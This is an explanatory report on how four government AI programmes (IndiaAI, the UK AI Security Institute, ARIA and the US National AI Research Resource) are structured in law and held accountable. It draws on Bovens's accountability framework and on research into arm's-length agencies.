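# Accountability of Government AI Programmes Run at Arm's Length

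## What arm's length and accountability mean for a public AI programme

Governments now fund research on artificial intelligence (AI), share out the computing power it needs and test the most capable AI models for dangers. Some do this from inside a ministry. Others set up a body at arm's length, meaning that ministers pay for it and answer for it in general terms but do not run it day to day. In either case, a citizen could ask who received public computing or money and what safety tests the programme required. The way to find out differs between IndiaAI in India, the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in the United Kingdom, and the National AI Research Resource in the United States. It depends partly on each programme's legal form.

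### The four programmes

IndiaAI offers Indian start-ups and researchers subsidised computing power and funds Indian AI models. India's cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees (then roughly 1.25 billion US dollars) for the work in March 2024. According to Digital India Corporation's *Organization Profile*, IndiaAI is one of the corporation's seven "Independent Business Divisions", and the corporation is a not-for-profit company that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up.

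The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, so that governments understand what the models can do. It has over 100 technical staff and had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26. In July 2026 the UK government broke up AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), lists where DSIT's other functions went.

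The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for research that has a high chance of failing and a large payoff if it works. Its 15 programmes include work on safe AI and cheaper AI hardware, but also on mitochondria and on aircraft-like platforms that stay in the atmosphere. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) lists 86 staff, spending of £152.3 million in the year to March 2026, and £514.1 million of live funding agreements. ARIA's parent department was also DSIT until July 2026, and is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

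The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and students access to computing, data, models and tools. Companies and federal agencies contribute many of these resources. A pilot began in 2024 and has supported over 800 research projects, with more than 25 private-sector partners. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency in charge and is setting up a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, at the University of California San Diego, and a partner at the University of Texas at Austin lead the centre.

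The citizen's question fits IndiaAI, ARIA and NAIRR well because all three give something out. AISI makes some grants, but its main work depends on companies handing over their models. A more useful version of the question for AISI is whose models it tested and what happened afterwards.

### Accountability as a relationship

Official documents use "accountability" loosely, often to mean good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower meaning that can be checked against the facts. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

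The actor can be one official or a whole organisation. The forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's boss. The forum also does not have to impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot enforce anything. Parliament then puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency.

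Publishing information does not by itself make a programme accountable. Suppose a programme publishes a spreadsheet every three months listing each company that received computing time, the number of hours and the price. For one company, which is training a large model, the "safety tests" column is empty. The programme is transparent, since anyone can see the gap. But nobody in particular has the job of asking about it, the programme need not reply to anyone who does, and it gets next year's budget whether or not it replies. If a parliamentary committee could call in the programme's head, ask why the column is empty, publish its view of the answer and press the minister to hold back money, the programme would be accountable for what is in the same spreadsheet. Bovens still thinks transparency matters a great deal, because a forum without information has nothing to ask about.

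Scholars disagree about the last part of the definition. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, even without sanctions. Bovens answers that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from supplying information at no risk. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined public reputation, and they need not actually happen. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the introductory chapter of a later book, keeps the same sequence of explanation, then questioning and judgement, then consequences. If a ministry answered every letter about missing safety tests politely and in full, but never stood to lose anything by its answers, it would be accountable on the looser view but not on Bovens's.

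Bovens also distinguishes consultation from accountability, because people give their views before a decision and an actor accounts for its conduct afterwards. NSF expects the NAIRR operations centre to gather input from researchers, which is consultation, and it credits the two universities with the "governance and accountability" that a national resource needs. Whether the centre is accountable depends on whom it must answer to and what they can do if its answers are unsatisfactory.

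### Four legal forms

A directorate is a unit of a ministry and has no legal existence of its own, so the ministry signs its contracts and owns its computers. Ministers can instruct it, move it or close it without passing a law. AISI is a directorate, so strictly speaking it is not at arm's length, however much freedom it has in practice (its recruitment page describes a structure that lets it "operate like a startup"). Two events in 2026 showed how close it is to ministers. In July an announcement was enough to move it to a different department. On the afternoon of 30 November, the prime minister had it publish a letter in which it had briefed him on growing AI risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

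An Act of the legislature creates a statutory corporation, sets its purpose and defines what ministers may do to it. The corporation is a legal person, so it can make contracts, employ people and go to court under its own name. ARIA is a statutory corporation under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022. The reorganisation of July 2026 gave it a new parent department but left it the same legal person under the same Act. The Act allows ARIA to give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure, so when a committee finds a failed project, the failure is not by itself proof of misconduct.

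A state-owned non-profit company has directors and a constitution like any other company, but it must put any surplus back into its purposes, and the state can own all of it. Indian lawyers call this a Section 8 company, after section 8 of the Companies Act 2013. Digital India Corporation is one. IndiaAI is a division of that corporation and, despite the word "independent" in its label, is not a separate legal person. A start-up that reaches an agreement with IndiaAI is legally dealing with the corporation, so a question about that agreement has to pass from the ministry to the corporation and then to one of its seven divisions.

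An outside operator under an award is an independent organisation that a government agency pays to do a defined job. In the United States the agency often uses a cooperative agreement, a kind of federal award under which the outside organisation does the work and the agency stays substantially involved. The University of California San Diego existed long before NAIRR and has its own governing board and many other funders. NSF's control over it as an operator comes mainly from the terms of the award, which let the agency require reports, hold back money or eventually choose another operator. NAIRR has a further layer, because the operations centre coordinates the organisations that provide the computing and does not own most of what they provide.

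Legal form does not explain every difference between the four. Ministers decide how much money each receives, for example, and can change their minds. DSIT (2025) planned to hold AISI, a directorate, at £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to keep its current operations going, while the budget of ARIA, a statutory corporation, rose from £184 million to £400 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, twice its planned annual budget.

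### Sponsor departments and accounting officers

The head of an arm's-length body does not sit in the legislature, so a minister has to speak for the body there. In the UK, that minister's ministry is called the sponsor department. It passes on the money that Parliament approves, agrees in writing how much the body may decide alone, and answers Parliament's questions about it. Its minister often appoints the body's leaders too, and at ARIA appoints the chair, the chief executive and the non-executive directors.

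An exchange in September 2026 had most of Bovens's elements of accountability: a forum with questions, an obligation to explain, and something that looks like a consequence. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote with questions about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who was taking a role at the AI company Anthropic. Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister at ARIA's sponsor department, replied with an account of what officials had known and what they had done about it. By then Clifford had resigned. It is hard to say how far the committee's questions caused this, since his stated reason was that he did not want the new role to distract from ARIA's work. McDonald also left the committee's questions about AI safety for another minister to answer. A citizen with a question about both ARIA and AISI may now run into the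 same division, because the two no longer share a parent department.

Because ministers change and few of them approve individual payments, the UK also makes one senior official, the accounting officer, personally answerable to Parliament for how a body spends public money. At ARIA this is the chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, whom DSIT's top accounting officer designated. She is responsible for the propriety and regularity of the spending (roughly, that it is honest and within what Parliament allowed), for keeping proper records and for safeguarding assets. She signs the annual accounts and takes personal responsibility for the judgements in them. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the UK's National Audit Office, audits the accounts. A directorate such as AISI has no accounting officer of its own, so the duty falls on the senior official of its ministry, who also has to account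 for much else.

### Four tests

The citizen's question and Bovens's definition together suggest four tests for a public AI programme.

Transparency is the simplest of them. It means that an outsider can find out who received what, and which safety tests the programme required, without relying on the programme's goodwill. ARIA reports that universities received 38.3% of the research funding it awarded in 2025–26, non-profit organisations 28.5% and companies 21.4%. These figures cover only the types of recipient. An outsider would need a list of names to identify the recipients, and the terms of the agreements to learn about the safety tests.

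Legislative scrutiny covers the rest of the accountability relationship Bovens describes. It concerns whether elected members can question somebody who knows the answer, reach a judgement, and make something happen as a result. Courts, auditors and newspapers can also hold a programme to account, but the legislature has wider powers because it votes the money and can rewrite the law.

Bovens's definition does not cover the risk of capture, in which a public body is steered towards the interests of the industry it funds, tests or depends on. A body could answer every committee faithfully and still lean towards industry, perhaps without its own staff noticing. Public bodies depend on industry in different ways. AISI values its "priority access to top models", which only the companies behind those models can give. NAIRR draws on its private partners for resources. Digital India Corporation plans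 to partner with industry to develop its own revenue. None of this proves capture, but each case is a reason to check for it.

The remaining test is the power to impose safety conditions. A safety condition is a duty to test, report on, secure or restrict an AI system, which somebody accepts in return for public money, computing or access. A programme that hands out grants or computing time can attach such duties to them. AISI has much less to offer a large AI company in return. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models, but the companies can decline both. If a programme has no power to require safety tests, it must answer the second half of the citizen's question by saying that it required none. A committee could hardly blame the programme's staff for that, and would have to take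 the matter up with the ministers and legislators who left them without the power.

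## Finding out what each body is in law and who answers for it

A public body's name is a poor guide to its legal position, as the word "independent" in IndiaAI's label showed. People who oversee public AI bodies or sign agreements with them can work out that position by asking the same six questions about each one.

The first step is to find the founding instrument, the document that created the body or gave it its job. It might be an Act, a company's constitution, a cabinet decision or an award notice, and occasionally the only record is a ministerial announcement. The second step is to check whether the body is a legal person. If it isn't, the legal person that contains it has to be identified, because the contracts, accounts and lawsuits will all be in that person's name. The remaining questions are who appoints the head, who signs the accounts, who can give the body binding orders, and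 whom a claimant would sue.

Different people may hold different powers over a body. A minister can choose its chair and still have no power to tell the chair which projects to fund. Official documents also conflict, because annual reports, websites and press releases paraphrase the founding instrument, sometimes loosely. Where they differ, the founding instrument is the one to trust. ARIA and IndiaAI both have official papers that would mislead a reader on a basic point.

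### ARIA

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* sets out nearly everything about ARIA's legal status and who answers for it. Section 1 establishes ARIA as a "body corporate", the usual statutory wording for a legal person. Under Schedule 1, ARIA is not a servant or agent of the Crown (the legal name for the central state), has none of the Crown's immunities, and owns its property separately, so a university in dispute over an ARIA grant would sue ARIA itself.

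The secretary of state appoints the chair and other non-executive members of ARIA's board, except the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who has a seat automatically. The secretary of state must also keep the non-executives in the majority. ARIA's annual report lists eight non-executives and four executives at the end of March 2026. "Secretary of State" in a UK Act means any cabinet minister with that title, so these powers over the board could pass to a new department in July 2026 without an amendment.

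The same annual report misleadingly lists the chief executive among the people the secretary of state appoints. Under the Act, the secretary of state appointed only the first, Ilan Gur. The chair chooses every later chief executive after consulting the other non-executives, and the secretary of state must consent but can refuse only on national security grounds. The chair, Matt Clifford, therefore presumably chose Kathleen Fisher, who took over in February 2026. His letter in the annual report calls the field of candidates one of the strongest he had seen, which fits the Act better than it fits the report's summary. Ministers may still have had a large say in practice, since they appoint the chair. But a committee that wanted to know why ARIA picked Fisher should ask the chair, although the annual report implies that it should ask the minister.

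UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a much larger public research funder than ARIA, is also a statutory corporation. Under UK Parliament's *United Kingdom Research and Innovation*, the schedule on its membership, the secretary of state appoints the chair, chief executive, chief finance officer and nine to twelve other members. Since the two bodies have the same legal form, ARIA's extra distance from ministers on appointments comes from the wording of its own statute.

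The secretary of state can dismiss executive members only for reasons of national security, but can remove non-executives, including the chair, for long absence or unfitness, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". A minister who disliked the chief executive's ordinary decisions would therefore have to work through the chair, and could replace the chair if that failed. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each.

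Clifford's departure shows how much depends on the chair. His term was due to run until August 2030, but he resigned in September 2026, and McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department began arranging to find a successor. Under the Act the chair appoints the executive members, including the chief financial officer, a post that ARIA had filled only on an interim basis when it published its accounts in July. On a plain reading, nobody else can fill that post permanently, so a long vacancy in the chair would delay the appointment as well as board meetings. Parliament has no formal part in choosing the next chair. When the bill was in the House of Lords, Lord Lansley proposed that the intended chair should first appear before a Commons committee, according to the amendment paper for UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, but the Act contains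 no such step.

#### Who can give ARIA orders

Under section 5, the secretary of state can direct how ARIA carries out its functions if the minister considers this "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", and ARIA must comply. The test is loose because "expedient" is broad and the minister judges whether it is met. The section does not require anyone to publish a direction or tell Parliament about it, so an outsider might never learn that one existed.

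This is the only power of direction in the Act, apart from directions about the form of ARIA's accounts. A minister who merely thought ARIA's work on brain interfaces was a waste of money could not order it to stop.

The minister does have less visible ways to influence ARIA. The secretary of state can attach conditions to ARIA's grants, and ARIA needs consent for what it pays its staff. A director general from its parent department observed three of the four board meetings in 2025–26. The UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) sets out the working relationship between the department and ARIA, and the department can revise it without a vote in Parliament. The agreement dates from February 2023, and by April the government had added a sentence committing ARIA to "have regard to" the contribution of its projects to climate targets. The commitment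 is probably weak because it is "without prejudice to ARIA's freedoms", though a sponsor official could still raise it at every meeting.

#### Tolerating failure is a permission

Section 3 of the ARIA Act, whose heading includes the words "tolerance to failure", provides only that ARIA "may" give weight to the benefits of risky research. In a statute, "may" normally gives a permission, so Clifford seems to overstate the section when he writes in the annual report that ARIA's risk appetite remains high, "as the ARIA Act mandates". A board that funded only safe projects would disappoint the people who designed ARIA, but it would not be breaking section 3.

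ARIA's duty, set out in section 2, is to have regard to the desirability of benefiting the UK through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life. If a committee asks why ARIA spent several million pounds on a high-risk project that came to nothing, ARIA can answer that the law allowed it to take the risk, though did not require it to, and that the people in charge thought the possible benefit was worth it. The committee can then press them on why they thought so.

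### AISI

Ministers announced the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025, both without an Act of Parliament. In October 2026 its website still listed it as a directorate of DSIT, although the government had by then moved it to the Cabinet Office, where it remained a directorate.

A directorate is not a legal person, so the remaining questions are about the Cabinet Office. AISI's staff are civil servants. Ministers cannot choose them freely, because the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 generally requires selection on merit after open competition. Once appointed, however, their decisions count in law as the minister's. ARIA's minister needs a national security reason to issue an order, whereas AISI's minister needs no such reason to ask for a study to stop or for a different model to be tested first. The Civil Service Code requires officials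 to be honest and objective, which would give staff grounds to object if a minister wanted them to misstate a test result, but little help against an instruction to study something else. The main restraint on such an instruction is probably the fear that good researchers would leave.

The chain of command is an ordinary civil service one. DSIT's (2026) statement of who accounts for its money describes authority passing from the permanent secretary (a ministry's most senior official) to directors general, then to directors and deputy directors. HM Treasury appoints the permanent secretary as the ministry's principal accounting officer. The statement includes a chart of every part of the system, which lists ARIA by name beside UKRI and the Information Commissioner's Office. AISI is not named because it falls within the box for the core department, so someone who used the chart as a list of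 public AI bodies would miss the one that tests the most dangerous models.

The statement also soon went out of date. DSIT published it on 14 July 2026, and eight days later *Machinery of Government changes* announced the department's break-up. Under the usual arrangements, the Cabinet Office's principal accounting officer now answers for AISI's spending.

To find the minister who answers for a body, it is safer to identify the department that houses or sponsors it and ask which of its ministers has that responsibility than to rely on job titles. Kanishka Narayan, the minister of state for AI, works across the Cabinet Office and ARIA's parent department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Penketh in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. But McDonald, the science minister, who also holds a post at the Department of Health and Social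 Care, answered the committee's questions about ARIA's chair.

A claimant cannot sue AISI by name. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, someone with a claim against central government sues the department concerned, or the Attorney General if it is unclear which department that is. That fallback could be useful in the months after a reorganisation.

### NAIRR

NAIRR is not a legal person. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (NSF, 2025), the solicitation for bids to run the operations centre, calls it "a vision for a national infrastructure". In law, there is a federal agency, a university, and an award that connects them. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a cooperative agreement worth $35 million over five years. Outsiders requesting the paperwork can quote the award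 number, 2616251.

The centre's founding instrument is therefore a set of documents. An NSF award consists of the award notice, the budget, the applicable conditions, any NSF announcement that the notice incorporates, and the university's proposal. Promises the university made to win the award can become obligations, so an overseer should read the proposal as well as the solicitation. The solicitation contains the terms that NSF expected to impose, and the signed agreement may differ in places.

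The supercomputer centre belongs to a school of the University of California San Diego, which is a campus of the University of California. The legal person is a corporation called The Regents of the University of California, which can sign agreements and appear in court. Suing it for damages in a federal court is difficult because it shares the state's immunity. In 1997 the US Supreme Court held that this immunity survived even though the federal government had promised to cover the university's losses. The case concerned a weapons laboratory that the university ran for the federal government.

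NSF wanted one institution clearly in charge. It would allow leaders from one additional institution if the bidder lacked some skill, but it considered any wider spread of leadership contrary to its goals. One of the winning team's five leaders is from the University of Texas at Austin, which will build the public portal, but the University of California holds the award and answers to NSF for all the work.

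The university nominates the centre's director, and NSF accepts that person by making the award. The solicitation requires the director to spend more than half of their working time on the job. Frank Würthwein, the director, also directs the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The rule does not forbid that, but the 24-month review would be a good time to ask how he divides his hours.

#### What the operator has to do

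The centre is responsible for running NAIRR from day to day. It has to build the portal where researchers request resources, support users, stay in contact with the companies and agencies that contribute computing, and develop measures of whether NAIRR is succeeding. NSF also wants it to be the "voice" of NAIRR to the public. The award does not pay for it to do research, buy or run the main computers, or hold the competitions that decide which resources join.

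In late 2026 the centre does not yet control who gets computing time either. Separate teams left over from the pilot review requests and maintain the database of projects that received resources. The centre has a year to submit a plan for that work and two years, until about September 2028, to complete any transfer. In the meantime, a citizen who asks the official voice of NAIRR who got computing time may find that another organisation has the records.

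NSF controls the centre through its NAIRR Program Management Office, whose staff may include people from partner agencies. The office works with the centre on its plans and measures of success, and must approve changes to how the pilot services operate. NSF reviews the centre's performance after 24 months, and the result affects how much support the centre gets for the remaining years. Good performance could lead to a renewal for five more years. Late annual reports delay the next instalment of funding.

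Only a Grants and Agreements Officer can commit money for NSF, not the officials who supervise the work. If the director hired ten people after an encouraging conversation with a programme officer, the university would bear the risk. An overseer who wants to know what NSF agreed to should ask for documents signed by a Grants and Agreements Officer, since emails from programme staff do not bind the agency.

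The centre must also set up a User Forum, whose members elect its chair and board. The forum can collect complaints and pass them on, but it cannot dismiss anyone or withhold money, so the consequences that Bovens's definition of accountability requires have to come mainly from NSF. NSF answers to elected politicians through its director, whom the president appoints with the Senate's approval.

### IndiaAI

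IndiaAI is the hardest of the four to place because official papers put it under two different bodies. When India's Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it gave the work to a division "under Digital India Corporation", according to the text on Narendra Modi's website, narendramodi.in. But *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a background paper from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, describes IndiaAI as a division "under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology" and leaves the corporation out of that description.

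The Cabinet's version is the better evidence because it is the decision itself, and Digital India Corporation also lists IndiaAI among its divisions. The press paper may be using shorthand, since the ministry set up the corporation and anything under the corporation is loosely under the ministry. People who deal with IndiaAI may hardly notice the difference. In 2025 its chief executive, Abhishek Singh, was also an additional secretary in the ministry, so he could have received letters sent to either body.

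The difference matters if, for example, a start-up loses its subsidised computing time halfway through training a model and wants compensation. If IndiaAI belongs to the corporation, the start-up's contract is with the corporation, and that is the party to sue. If IndiaAI belonged to the ministry, the contract would be in the name of the President of India and the defendant would be the Union of India. The money would also be in different accounts, a different official would answer for it, and a request for records would go to a different information officer. An easy way to check any one agreement is to look at the parties named on the signed copy.

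IndiaAI is only as independent as the corporation's board and the ministry allow, because "Independent Business Division" is not a term in the Companies Act 2013. The board is responsible for all seven of the corporation's divisions, including the India Semiconductor Mission and a language-translation service, so the directors cannot give IndiaAI their full attention. Under the Act, the board approves the annual financial statements, and then either the chair or two directors sign them on its behalf.

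Neither the Cabinet text nor the corporation's public profile lists the directors or shows who appoints IndiaAI's head. Indian companies file their directors' names and their articles of association (the company's internal rules) with the Registrar of Companies, so an overseer can find out more there. In many Indian government companies, the articles let the President, which in practice means the ministry, give the board binding directives. If Digital India Corporation's articles contain such a clause, the ministry has the legal power to direct IndiaAI through the board. If they don't, the ministry's power rests on its position as founder and funder.

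### Other hosts, and the four compared

Other governments have put their AI safety institutes inside existing bodies. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an incorporated administrative agency. Such agencies are legal persons, and the responsible minister appoints the head and sets multi-year goals. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body that is also a legal person. In both countries, then, the host would sign contracts, and an overseer would need to read the host's statute to find out what ministers can order. Both institutes are further removed from ministers than AISI is, at least on paper. India's AI Safety Institute has a looser structure. The Press Information Bureau places it within the IndiaAI Mission and mentions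 a May 2025 call for partner institutions to join it, so each partner may be a separate legal person with its own board.

The table gives the position of the four main bodies in December 2026. For NAIRR it describes the operations centre.

| | ARIA | AISI | NAIRR Operations Center | IndiaAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Act of 2022 | None beyond ministerial announcements | NSF award of 2026, including the university's proposal | Cabinet approval of March 2024 |
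| Legal person | ARIA itself | No; part of the Cabinet Office | No; part of the University of California | No; part of Digital India Corporation |
| Who appoints the head | The chair, whom the secretary of state appoints; ministers can refuse consent only on security grounds | The civil service, generally after open competition | The university proposes; NSF accepts through the award | Not in the Cabinet text or the company's profile |
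| Who signs the accounts | The chief executive, as accounting officer | The Cabinet Office's principal accounting officer, for the whole department | The university, for its own accounts; the director certifies project reports to NSF | The corporation's chair or two directors, for the whole company |
| Who can give orders | The secretary of state, on national security; otherwise only through conditions on money and consent to pay | Ministers, on almost anything | NSF, within the terms of the award | The corporation's board; perhaps the ministry, depending on the articles |
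| Whom to sue | ARIA | The Cabinet Office, or the Attorney General in cases of doubt | The Regents of the University of California | Digital India Corporation |

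## Deciding how much distance to give a programme

Governments usually put a body at arm's length for one of four reasons: hiring, shelter from elections, credible commitment or tolerance of failure. Each works differently, and a programme may badly need one but not the others.

### How distance is supposed to help

A ministry's pay scales and recruitment rules are written for thousands of ordinary posts, so it can lose a good engineer to a company while it is still interviewing. A separate body is its own employer and can move faster. Digital India Corporation, for example, plans to recruit "both from government and the market". Legal separation doesn't guarantee control over pay, though. ARIA needs the minister's consent for what it pays. Separation isn't always necessary, either. AISI is a directorate, and it has drawn top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies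 offer, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

Protecting a programme from electoral pressure matters when the right decision is awkward for a minister in the short term. Suppose testers find a serious flaw in a model a month before its developer is due to announce a data centre in a marginal constituency. The minister has a reason to withhold the result, but an agency head on a fixed term, whom the minister cannot dismiss for causing embarrassment, has much less reason to do so.

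Credible commitment means that a government binds itself so that others will believe its promises. A ministry might ask AI companies for unreleased models and promise that only safety testers will see the results. Once it has the results, it has reasons to break the promise, perhaps to win an argument about regulation or to help a domestic rival. The companies foresee this and withhold their models, which leaves even an honest ministry worse off. The promise is easier to believe if the results are held by a body that ministers cannot order to release them. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, traces the argument to Kydland and Prescott's 1977 work on monetary policy. He adds, following Giandomenico Majone, that credibility matters most where a government cannot use coercion. This applies to AISI, which has no legal power to make companies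 share models.

ARIA's reason for distance is tolerance of failure, which might need protection. Suppose a fund backs ten unrelated projects at £1 million each, and each has a one-in-ten chance of producing £30 million of benefit. The expected benefit is £30 million for £10 million spent, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%. A minister who might have to defend ten failures in the Commons may well prefer ten safe projects that each return slightly more than they cost.

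Distance can also help ministers. In published evidence to a UK Commons committee, one witness suggested that without arm's-length bodies, ministers could end up "drowned in operational detail".

### What distance costs

The obvious drawback of distance is that ministers have less control. In April 2025 the Cabinet Office began a review of every arm's-length body, intending to close or merge some and take others back into departments. It wanted to bring "ministerial, elected, scrutiny" back to major decisions, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Government to review every quango "to see if its existence is justified"* ("quango" is the British nickname for such bodies).

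A less obvious drawback of distance is that it blurs who is to blame. *Autonomous Agencies, Happy Citizens* (Overman, 2017) compared surveys of satisfaction with tax and police services in 15 countries and found no sign that separate agencies made people more satisfied. In countries with a separate tax agency, however, unhappy taxpayers blamed the agency and were less unhappy with the government.

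*Lessen uit verzelfstandiging* (Overman, 2017), a Dutch essay on the lessons of creating agencies, gives examples of politicians using an agency's distance to shift blame and take credit. When the Dutch social insurance bank paid people's care budgets late or not at all, the responsible junior minister survived the parliamentary debates, but the bank's director lost her job. Ministers repeatedly blamed ProRail, the state-owned company that manages the railway tracks, for broken points and cancelled trains. But when work around Utrecht's main station came in cheaper than expected, the ministry claimed the saving as its own. IndiaAI's structure would also make it easy to shift blame, because a ministry, a company and a division could each blame another.

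Distance is also hard to undo. The Dutch government announced that it would take ProRail back into the ministry, then chose a milder change after consultants estimated the cost of a full reorganisation. Turning a directorate into an independent body is easier than the reverse, which is a reason to start with a directorate when the need for distance is unclear.

### What the research found

None of the four mechanisms guarantees better work. *Agencification and Public Sector Performance* (Overman and van Thiel, 2015) compared how far 20 countries had moved public tasks into semi-autonomous agencies with how well their public sectors performed. Countries that used agencies more tended to have lower public sector output and efficiency. Overman reports that the relationship held after he allowed for the size of public spending, the regulatory burden and the balance between market and state in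 delivering services.

This comparison covers whole countries at one point in time, so it cannot show which way causation runs. Meijer (2016), in *The Proliferation of Autonomous Agencies*, a review of Overman's doctoral thesis, points out that some post-communist governments created agencies because their ministries were already performing badly. He also notes that agencies created before 1980 were associated with a better-performing public sector in seven of eight sectors. One part of the thesis had a stronger design, because it followed agency and ministry staff in three organisations over time. The agency staff became less satisfied, mainly with the focus on results and their career prospects, which is a reason to doubt that distance alone will solve a hiring problem.

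A newer study looks at individual purchases. Cingolani and Fazekas (2019), in *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*, collected about 14,000 contracts that 99 agencies in Germany, Spain and the UK awarded between 2006 and 2016. They matched these with similar contracts from the rest of central government, by product, value, year and type of buyer. Their measure of savings was the discount that the winning bidder offered on the buyer's reference price. Agencies got an average discount of 9.4%, against 6.6% for the comparison group. Agencies at least six years old did 5.2 percentage points better than their comparison group and younger ones only 2.0. The average also hides big differences between countries:

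| Agencies compared with matched central government contracts | UK | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings (percentage points) | +0.3 (not significant) | −0.8 (not significant) | +7.3 |
| Number of bidders | +2.1 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Days taken to decide | +47.5 | +0.3 (not significant) | −29.5 |

The headline saving comes largely from Spain. British agencies attracted more bidders but took almost seven weeks longer to choose one, which weakens the claim that arm's-length bodies work faster. The UK savings figure is based on only 357 agency contracts, so the true effect could be a modest gain or loss.

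The wider literature offers even weaker evidence on results. Dan's *The Effects of Agency Reform in Europe* reviewed 72 studies and found that only five (7%) had evidence on outcomes outside the agency. Most measured internal processes, where the effects were often good, but 46% reported problems of fragmentation, coordination or organisational stability. Governments don't seem to have weighed such evidence closely in any case. In *Trends in the Public Sector*, van Thiel (2004) analysed 124 decisions that created 392 Dutch quangos and concluded that their spread was more a trend than a well-informed choice.

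Gilardi instead studied when governments choose to give regulators independence. He scored 33 regulators in seven countries on 21 features of their legal position, each from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores in groups. One feature is who appoints the regulator's head, which scores 0 if one or two ministers do and 1 if the board does. UKRI would score 0 on this feature, and ARIA would score at or near the top. Where a ministry did the regulating itself, he scored the case 0 overall.

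Economic regulators, such as those for electricity and telecommunications, had more independence than social regulators, such as those for food safety. Governments also gave regulators less independence where many parties or institutions could block a change of policy, presumably because their promises were already hard to reverse. These factors and their interaction explained about 47% of the variation in independence. In his later book, *Delegation in the Regulatory State*, Gilardi found the same broad pattern across 17 countries and seven sectors. He also found that governments tended to use agencies to limit what their successors could do.

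The pattern fits the credibility argument, but it shows only that governments act as if independence builds trust. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) describes a direct test, in which the independence of competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. The article notes that independence in practice might matter even where independence on paper does not.

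Distance can also leave a body with more people to please. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, split accountability into five meanings: transparency (did the body reveal the facts?), liability (did it face consequences?), controllability (did it do what its principal wanted?), responsibility (did it follow the rules?) and responsiveness (did it meet people's needs?). He studied ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet domain names, and argued that it swung between these meanings as different groups pressed for different ones, a condition he called "multiple accountabilities disorder". A single case shows that this can happen, not how often, but NAIRR's operations centre also deals with groups that want different things. NSF wants it to meet the terms of the award, researchers want computing time, and the companies that donate resources have their own wishes.

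Little of this evidence applies directly to small AI bodies, because the studies measure national efficiency scores, procurement prices and investment, not whether a safety test was accurate or a research bet was wise. All four programmes are also young, and the procurement savings came mostly from older agencies. The studies do undermine the general assumption that a body will work better because it is further from ministers. Anyone proposing distance for an AI programme should name the mechanism they are relying on and explain why a ministry could not get the same benefit. They should also plan for supervision. In Kim and Cho's study of 44 South Korean agencies, which Cingolani and Fazekas summarise, freedom over staff and money was associated with worse performance, and assessment of results with better performance.

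### The UK's three tests

In the UK, a department that wants a new arm's-length body must show that the body's function meets at least one of three tests, quoted in the Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023). The function passes if it is technical and "needs external expertise to deliver", if it needs to be, and be seen to be, delivered with "absolute political impartiality", or if it must be delivered independently of ministers "to establish facts and/or figures with integrity".

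AISI passes the first test as worded. Measuring what a frontier model can do is clearly technical work, and in September 2026 the AI minister relied on such measurements in a statement to Parliament. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. But AISI already employs the experts it needs inside a ministry, so passing the test shows that the work needs specialists but does not show that they need a separate employer.

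The second test is a closer call. Checking a model for dangerous abilities isn't a party-political act like drawing constituency boundaries. But the same ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, so a sceptic could suspect them of softening bad news. AISI works close to ministers by design. In September 2026 its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). I think it is arguable whether AISI's published findings meet this test, but its advice to ministers does not, because nobody expects that advice to look detached from government.

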